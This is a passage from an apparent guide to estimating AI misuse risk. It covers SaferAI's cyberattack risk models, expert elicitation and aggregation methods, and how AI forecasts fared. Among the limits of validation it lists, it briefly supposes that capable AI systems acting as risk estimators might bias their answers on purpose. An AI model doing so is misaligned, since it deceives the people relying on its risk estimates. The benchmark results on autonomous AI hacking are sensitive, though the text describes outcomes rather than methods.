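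Comparing the risk in two situations is often more reliable than estimating the risk in one. If the company overestimates the number of criminal groups by a factor of three, its estimates of harm with and without the AI system will both be three times too high, but the error won't change the ratio between them.

### From test scores to damage

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem of rare accidents with many causes, and they developed probabilistic risk assessment to deal with it. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each failure and combine these estimates. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

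SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has adapted this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine cyberattack models built with it.

**Scenarios.** The modelers described each attack by its attacker, target and method. Their categories allowed about 560 combinations. They dropped unrealistic and near-duplicate ones, favored common types of attack and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference.

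Each scenario has four risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. The modelers break the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' methods under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. They count a goal as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

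Deciding how finely to divide a scenario takes judgment. Small steps are easier to match to particular tests, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But a specialist who estimates the chance that an attacker "gets in" can draw on everything she knows about break-ins, whereas any list of specific methods will leave some out. The modelers therefore leave a step whole if they have data on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how they do it.

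**Baseline without AI.** The modelers estimate every factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI. They use reports from police, government agencies and security companies, and a specialist reviews each model. The baseline has to be accurate because the harm that AI adds is the difference between the estimates with and without AI. In the earlier example of 50 criminal groups, the company estimated that AI raised the success rate from 2% to 3%. If the true rate with AI were 2.4%, the company would have overestimated that rate by a quarter, but the added harm by a factor of 2.5.

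An **indicator** is a test result used as evidence about a risk factor. SaferAI used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real security flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The modelers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. Neither benchmark tests how well a system can trick people, so the specialists had to extrapolate from technical skills for attacks that begin with a deceptive email.

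**Expert mapping.** Specialists then translate test results into risk estimates. For each factor, the modelers name a benchmark task and ask the specialists to estimate the factor's value if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI system could reliably complete. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The model of ransomware against small companies needed 50 estimates from each specialist, all with a range and reasons. SaferAI invited 43 specialists, and the nine who took part followed a set elicitation procedure.

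**Aggregation.** A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark results to the risk factors, so an analyst can enter new results and update the whole model. The steps of an attack combine as follows:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 if step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 if step 2 succeeded) × …

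If an attacker can try two independent methods at some step, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For methods that work 30% and 20% of the time, that chance is 44%.

A computer then picks a specialist at random, draws a value for each factor from that specialist's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a possible yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses. Using one specialist's ranges for each run keeps a pessimist's high figures together, which partly allows for correlated errors. This method doesn't help if all the specialists are wrong in the same direction.

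### What the nine models showed

SaferAI published the models in December 2025. They cover attackers from level 1, amateurs, to level 5, the most capable states.

| Attack | Attacker level | Estimated effect of AI from late 2025 on expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and fraudulent emails | 1 | increase, the largest of the nine |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | increase |
| Theft of passwords for resale | 2 | increase |
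| Overloading a service with traffic | 3 | increase |
| Ransomware against a small company | 3 | increase |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | decrease |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | increase |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | increase |
| Espionage | 5 | decrease |

In some scenarios AI increased risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by raising their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, so a company that only limited how fast its users could work would miss much of the added risk.

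Human specialists estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In the one scenario that both humans and AI estimated, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average and 15% at most. They disagreed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the AI estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the AI's. The AI estimates also varied less. They sometimes fell when the benchmark task got harder, which makes little sense because a system that could do the harder task could also do the easier ones.

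The human specialists were also inconsistent. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. SaferAI also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some specialists disagreed with their colleagues without being less certain. This doesn't show who was right, because nobody knows the true values.

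The decreases for espionage and for ransomware against large companies are probably not real findings. The AI estimators argued that current tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues noticed another cause. For quantities, they calculate an average from the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

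A factor with a most likely value of 10 and a possible range of 5 to 100 has an average of about 24. If an estimator narrows the range to between 5 and 15 but keeps the most likely value at 10, the average falls to 10. The AI estimators often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so expected damage could fall even though they thought AI had made little difference.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and choosing which to reduce first.

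### How quickly the inputs went out of date

The AI systems behind these estimates could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Hacking ability has since advanced rapidly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but by December the company's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so in every completed run, without human help.

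Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The Institute had switched off the systems' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

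SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI are therefore obsolete after a year. The models also include estimates for a system that can do every task in both benchmarks, and analysts can now use those as a rough guide. But once a system reaches that level, the models produce the same estimates for it and for any more capable successor. The modelers would need harder tests and new expert estimates to distinguish between the two systems.

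Separate estimates for each step can still show what a single result like Zero Energy leaves out. The security company Irregular tested particular skills, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

If an attack needed all three skills and succeeded at these rates, evasion would now cap its overall success rate at 52%, however much the other two skills improved. Zero Energy had no defenders to evade, so it provides little evidence about this step. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. A company could reasonably conclude that detecting intruders has become a more valuable safeguard, although success rates on test tasks are only a rough guide to real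 attacks.

### How a chain of steps misleads

The most obvious danger is that the model leaves out a route to harm. Nine scenarios cannot cover all cyberattacks, so their combined damage will tend to understate the total. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a 22-expert workshop thought many current risk models may give only lower bounds. A company can use a lower bound to help choose between safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe to release.

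These models' estimates can't even be treated as lower bounds. SaferAI left out improvements in defense and assumed that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards completely, and both choices raise the estimates. The omissions don't reliably cancel out, so the total could be too high or too low.

Some new attacks cannot be modeled as an increase over a baseline. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Modelers would have to estimate the number of attempts from scratch.

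Long chains of conditions can also make estimates too low, because attackers who fail one way often try another. If an attack has five necessary steps and each works 70% of the time, multiplying gives a 17% chance of success. If the attackers have a second, independent method for each step that works equally often, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole attack 62%.

The product is also too low if specialists forget that less skilled attackers tend to drop out along the way. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%. The true success rate is about 30%, because nearly everyone who reaches the later steps is skilled. SaferAI tries to prevent this by asking specialists for the chance of passing each step given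 success at the one before. This is hard to estimate, especially when an attacker has to repeat a step several times and the specialist must combine the repetitions into one figure.

Shared errors are harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. They add that most current models treat the inputs as independent. In SaferAI's models, a specialist who overestimates what a Cybench score means in practice will overestimate every step that depends on it.

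A detailed calculation can also look more accurate than it is. A computer can calculate expected damage to the nearest dollar even if the inputs are guesses. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, and preferred estimates accurate to within a factor of ten. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues go further in their version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI, placing likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving exact figures.

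### The lesson of the Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry has faced these problems too. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. Its executive summary made the risk from reactors look very small by comparing it with more familiar dangers.

In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But the group concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results, and the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

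Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. Its breakdown of how accidents happen was therefore more useful than its estimate of the total risk. An AI company would do well to use a formal model first to find the steps that matter, and only then to estimate the overall risk, with wide margins of error.

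The comparison also has limits, because a reactor has a fixed design and engineers can test its pumps and valves thousands of times, while AI systems and attackers' methods keep changing.

### Checking a model without waiting for a catastrophe

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues describe why nobody can yet do the same for catastrophic AI risk:

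- The catastrophes have not happened, and few people record near misses.
- Sources disagree widely about the damage from past cyberattacks, so even a test against past events would be unreliable.
- As criminals adopt AI, data on attacks without it will become scarce, and modelers will lose their baseline.
- AI estimators may share the blind spots of the systems whose risk they are estimating, and more capable ones might even bias their answers on purpose.
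- Experts have not agreed on how good a model must be before a company or government relies on it.

Some partial checks are possible now. The simplest is to vary each input and see how much the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies five inputs with independent errors, one uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other four by a factor of 2. The product is uncertain by a factor of about 15. Removing all the uncertainty in the other four would lower that only to 10, whereas narrowing the most uncertain input to a factor of 3 would lower it to about 6. The company should spend its research budget on that input.

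It can also test single steps by comparing the specialists' predictions with the results of trials in which volunteers attack a practice network with and without AI. These trials can show that the estimate for a step is badly wrong, though they can't confirm the total.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different structures. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard first, the company can choose that safeguard with more confidence, provided the models don't rely on the same experts and data. Modelers should record the evidence for every assumption, and revise the model when new evidence contradicts an assumption or when a much more capable AI system comes out.

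SaferAI defends its numbers mainly by arguing that publishing them lets experts see where they disagree and correct the estimates together. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly figures don't change, people will know that something in the model needs review, while a prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to prove wrong. This is a good reason to write a model down but a weaker reason to trust its results, because experts can locate their disagreement precisely and still have no evidence to settle it.

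Making an error explicit also helps only if someone notices it. One question in the 1975 experiment was how many postcards Philadelphia students had sent to a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published article said 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong admitted that the mistake had got past proofreading and that other papers had repeated the figure without question.

A company can test whether its reviewers would catch such mistakes by planting errors in a model. SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it for review to a security specialist, who objected to all three. The test showed that this one reviewer could recognize figures that conflicted with his own knowledge, but it didn't show that the other nine were correct. It is easy to repeat, and a reviewer who misses the planted errors has probably missed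 real ones too.

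## How to run structured judgment when data are scarce

A formal model often needs figures that no records contain, so experts have to estimate them. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates as a drawback of Bayesian network models. If nobody can break the risk into parts, experts have to estimate the total. In both cases, the company should settle the procedure before anyone gives a number.

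### From question to answer

Suppose a company wants to know how likely it is that criminals will use its new AI system to cause a very large loss. Most procedures follow roughly these steps:

1. Staff write a question with one clear answer. "Could the system enable a serious attack?" is too vague. A better version asks whether, if the company releases the system on March 1 with its current safeguards, a cyberattack that uses it will cause at least $1 billion in losses within 12 months. Staff also name the person who will decide whether an attack counts.
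2. They choose perhaps five to ten people who know different parts of the problem, such as an investigator of ransomware gangs, a tester of AI systems and an insurer who has paid claims. The team that built the system can answer questions but shouldn't vote.
3. Each expert reads the same evidence and privately writes down a lowest plausible probability, a highest one, a best guess and the reasons.
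4. A facilitator shows everyone the figures and reasons without names. The experts look for facts they had missed and for signs that someone read the question differently.
5. Each expert privately makes a second estimate. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.
6. Staff combine the second estimates by a rule they chose at the start, and report the individual figures beside the result.

If the head of security announces her estimate before the other four people have written theirs, they will tend to stay close to it, and the company will have something closer to one independent opinion than to five.

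Even large surveys have trouble with the first step, defining exactly what experts should judge. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to imagine that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. They acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. Their severity scale also had no category for a loss of $50 billion, because "severe" ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion.

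The Forecasting Research Institute has run into similar problems. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030, and at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be sure that progress will be slow and still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected. Testing a question on a few people who are looking for ways to misread it would catch some of these faults with little effort.

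### Delphi and IDEA

In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described the Delphi method. In their experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires without meeting, and received information about one another's reasoning between rounds. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody could check whether the estimates had converged on the right number.

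In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed later experiments that used questions with known answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals' estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results support choosing Delphi over a meeting more strongly than they support trusting a Delphi estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

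Unlike Delphi, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk between their two private estimates, with a facilitator who makes sure everyone is heard. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved both. All the groups used IDEA, so the study can't show whether IDEA is better than Delphi. Murray and colleagues describe their exercise with nine cybersecurity specialists as a modified Delphi, but the specialists discussed their disagreements between rounds, as in IDEA.

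### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert's estimate equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions to which only the organizers know the answers.

For each question, an expert gives three figures. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. These figures mark out four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the truth in the four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern as:

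gap = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have fallen there. If Ana's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and Ben's are 5, 5, 5 and 5 because his ranges are far too narrow, the gap is 0.89 for Ana and 20.4 for Ben. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a gap at least that large by chance. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a score of 0.83 for Ana and 0.00014 for Ben.

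An expert's information score is higher the narrower their ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score. If Ben scores 2 for information and Ana scores 1, their weights are 0.00028 and 0.83, so Ben has almost no influence. Calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so experts can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges.

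In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 earlier studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. The improvement came from narrower ranges, since calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

An AI company could take its test questions from unpublished trials of earlier systems. Weighting experts by their answers would be useful for estimating similar quantities, such as the success rate of volunteers attacking a practice network. Using the same weights to estimate the risk of a catastrophe assumes that experts who do well on the test questions also judge that risk well, and the one large tournament that could have supported this assumption did not support it.

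### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed their 2019 protocol for decisions such as whether to buy a company. Before looking at the evidence, the decision-makers list a few factors that should determine the choice. Different people then assess each factor without seeing the other assessments, comparing the case with similar ones where they can. The decision-makers discuss the factors one at a time and only then form an overall judgment.

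For a release decision, experts might separately rate how much the system helps attackers, how well its safeguards withstood testing, how quickly the company would notice misuse and whether it could withdraw the system. A frightening demonstration would then affect the rating of how much the system helps attackers, but not the rating of its safeguards.

The main evidence for the protocol comes from job interviews. Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits after finding that his assessments of officer candidates were nearly worthless. Interviewers had to score six traits separately before giving an overall impression. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted performance moderately well, and so did the overall impression, which had been almost useless in the old interviews. The case for using the protocol on corporate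 or AI decisions extrapolates from such results.

| Procedure | What happens between first impressions and the final answer | How the estimates become one answer | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | experts read anonymous figures and reasons | median or mean | large panels that can't meet |
| IDEA | experts discuss their reasons with a facilitator | usually an equal-weighted mean | a small panel supplying inputs to a formal model |
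| Classical model | staff score the experts on test questions | performance-weighted average | quantities similar to ones with known answers |
| Mediating assessments | the committee discusses one factor at a time | an overall judgment at the end | a ruling on whether to release |

### Combining five probabilities

Suppose five experts put the chance of the $1 billion attack at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 11.4% and their median is 4%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Staff convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root. This gives odds of 0.058, which convert back to a probability of 5.4%.

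The rules respond differently when one expert changes her mind:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 4%, 10%, 40% | 11.4% | 4% | 5.4% |
| Lowest falls from 1% to 0.01% | 11.2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Highest rises from 40% to 80% | 19.4% | 4% | 7.6% |

The mean is more sensitive to one worried expert's high estimate than the geometric mean of odds or the median. The geometric mean of odds can fall by more than half because one person wrote 0.01% instead of 1%, although few people can tell such small probabilities apart. The median does not change in either case. This protects the company from a careless or strategic answer, but it also means that one person's well-founded warning has no effect on the result.

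The best rule for combining experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If they hold rival theories and the company thinks each is equally likely to be right, the chance of harm is the mean of their probabilities. If each expert has different noisy evidence about the same risk, averaging the odds makes more sense.

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of the odds method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their version raises the combined odds to a power, which pushes the estimate away from 50%, and it outperformed several common rules for combining forecasts. That adjustment would be risky for rare harms. A power of 2 would turn the company's 5.4% into 0.3%, and there is no record of catastrophes to test whether the adjustment makes the estimate more accurate.

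The choice of rule affects a decision only when the rules' results fall on different sides of the cutoff for acting. If a safeguard would prevent the $1 billion loss entirely, it is worth up to $114 million by the mean, $54 million by the geometric mean of odds and $40 million by the median. Every rule supports buying the safeguard at $30 million, only the mean supports it at $80 million, and no rule supports it at $150 million. Because the rule can determine the decision, staff must choose it before they see the estimates. If the experts had all given figures between 6% and 10%, all three rules would have given about 8%. When a company's decision depends on the rule, it should find out what the expert who said 40% knows before it debates which average to use.

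### How forecasts of AI turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats, and others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. They worked alone and then in teams, with incentives to persuade one another. The two groups still disagreed after months of debate. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%.

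Outcomes are now available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
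| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more than specialists. They did not underestimate technology in general, since both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tons among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

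Combining judgments helped considerably, as the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it was no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. So a company that convenes a panel to predict next year's test scores should draw the trend line first, and ask the panel to explain any median forecast below the line.

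Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was essentially unrelated to their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the rest, so we can't use the scores to tell whether 3% or 0.4% is the better estimate. Using Cooke's weights for catastrophes has the same problem.

The Institute has since surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. One event can't refute a 60% forecast, but the solution came less than a year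 into the 15-year forecast period.

Other forecasts were also too low, as Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd is a panelist, and his own forecasts for two tests were higher than most:

| Test | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Actual score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 32% | 40% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% | 53% |

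A median can also hide a minority that is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, although the median forecast was low.

The panel adjusted its forecast, but not by enough. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

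Some AI forecasts have been more accurate. The Epoch AI article *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate survey and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk models, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. So forecasters who underestimate what AI systems can do won't necessarily underestimate the harm those systems cause.

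### The 272-expert Delphi study

The largest Delphi study of AI risk appeared in June 2026. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Between rounds, the experts saw the distribution of answers and each other's anonymous reasons.

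By the account on the researchers' own page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%. These were the estimates for three of the most severe:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
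|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes (1 − 0.9^18), because they did not ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes probably overlap.

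The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much lower figures in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if it happens, it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

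Some of the gap probably comes from the method. The Delphi study reported means, while the Institute reported medians, and in the five-expert example above the mean was nearly three times the median. The Delphi definition also included harms to rights and democracy. The study's experts may have been unusually worried, since many volunteered and they rated only risks in their own fields. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

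Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as a summary of what the experts believe, and note that the experts had no record of accurate forecasting. The study is more useful for choosing which risks to examine first than for deciding whether a particular risk exceeds a company's limit. Even the ranking is uncertain near the top, because the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap.

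### AI systems as panelists

AI systems can answer a panel's questions in minutes, and on ordinary forecasting questions they are now about as accurate as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two on real events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024.

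A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that objection, because people and AI programs answered the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points, so including more programs didn't make up for including worse ones.

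These results concern events that happen soon and can be checked. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander names conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if something else happens first, as an open problem. A company deciding whether to release a system needs this kind of forecast, because it has to predict what criminals will do if it releases the system with certain safeguards.

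The experts that SaferAI simulated with AI estimated a lower total risk than the human experts, and Murray and colleagues found that the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The AI estimators were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about the most capable systems, where there was the least experience to draw on. A company can use AI estimators to find arguments that its panel has missed, or to fill in many inputs provisionally, but it should report their figures separately, because personas played by the same AI system share its blind spots and don't count as independent experts.

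### What a larger panel cannot fix

A short formula shows why shared blind spots matter. If every expert's error has the same typical size and any two experts' errors correlate at r, the typical error of the average of n experts, as a fraction of one expert's error, is:

√(r + (1 − r) / n)

| Number of experts | Independent errors (r = 0) | Half-shared errors (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
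| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 272 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

If experts' errors were independent, a panel of 272 would be about five times as accurate as a panel of ten. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the 262 extra experts reduce the error by less than 5%. Experts who read the same papers and have never seen the harm they are estimating probably share many of their errors. Money is better spent on a few people with different experience than on more people of the same kind.

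Private estimates stop a few confident people from dominating, and averaging removes much of the scatter among people judging the same evidence. Neither method can supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. If no expert knows whether criminals could evade detection with the system's help, a second round of estimates may bring their figures closer together without making them more accurate. The experts' written reasons are then the most useful result. If four of the five say their answer depends on detection, the company should postpone the vote and test whether the system can evade detection on a defended network.

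## What to do when a model and the experts disagree

A careful panel and a careful formal model can still give very different answers. Suppose a company's model estimates a 1% chance of the $1 billion cyberattack, while its experts estimate 10%. The company should first find out why the estimates differ, before averaging them or trusting whoever is more senior.

The two figures may be estimates of different things. If a model gives a 1% chance of an attack over the next year and experts give 10% over the next ten years, they agree, because a 1% chance each year adds up to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99^10). Staff should check that both estimates are based on the same period, safeguards and kinds of attack.

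An expert may also know a fact that is missing from the model. If the modelers assumed that the system has no internet access, but an engineer knows that it will get access next month, the modelers should change the input and rerun the calculation rather than weigh the engineer's opinion against the old result.

The modelers and the experts may also have started from the same evidence, such as one set of hacking benchmarks. In that case, they disagree about what the scores mean, and combining their figures adds less information than it seems to. The company can ask each side to list its evidence and see how much overlaps.

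### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas, gave an example of when to abandon a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it.

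In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an expert overrides it on learning that he has just broken his leg. The example is persuasive because anyone can check that the leg is broken, and the injury will almost certainly keep him at home. A misuse analyst has similar grounds to override an urgent alert score if the account belongs to a firm that the company hired to test its filters, but not if the user merely seems harmless to her.

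Experts who may override a formula tend to find too many "broken legs", cases where a fact the formula ignores makes its verdict wrong. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 mistakes are broken legs. An expert catches all ten, but also reverses 40 other verdicts, about 90% of which were right. She corrects about 14 mistakes and makes about 36 new ones.

Something similar seems to happen in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier abstract of the paper, which covers 131 locations, reports that workers stayed about 15% longer once a firm used the test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test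 more often made worse hires on average. Overruling was not randomly assigned, so the managers who did it most may have differed in other ways. But if managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, those who overruled the test more often should have made better hires.

Overrides do better in some settings. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a computer's figures. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large adjustments helped most and small ones often reduced accuracy, perhaps because planners made large changes when they knew something specific and small ones out of habit. Upward adjustments were less reliable than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too hopeful about sales. A team that wants to release its AI system may likewise be too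 hopeful when it adjusts a risk estimate.

### Combining two estimates

If the company has checked all this and the figures still differ, it can combine them. In 1969, the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a rule for weighting two forecasts by how large their errors usually are and how far they share them:

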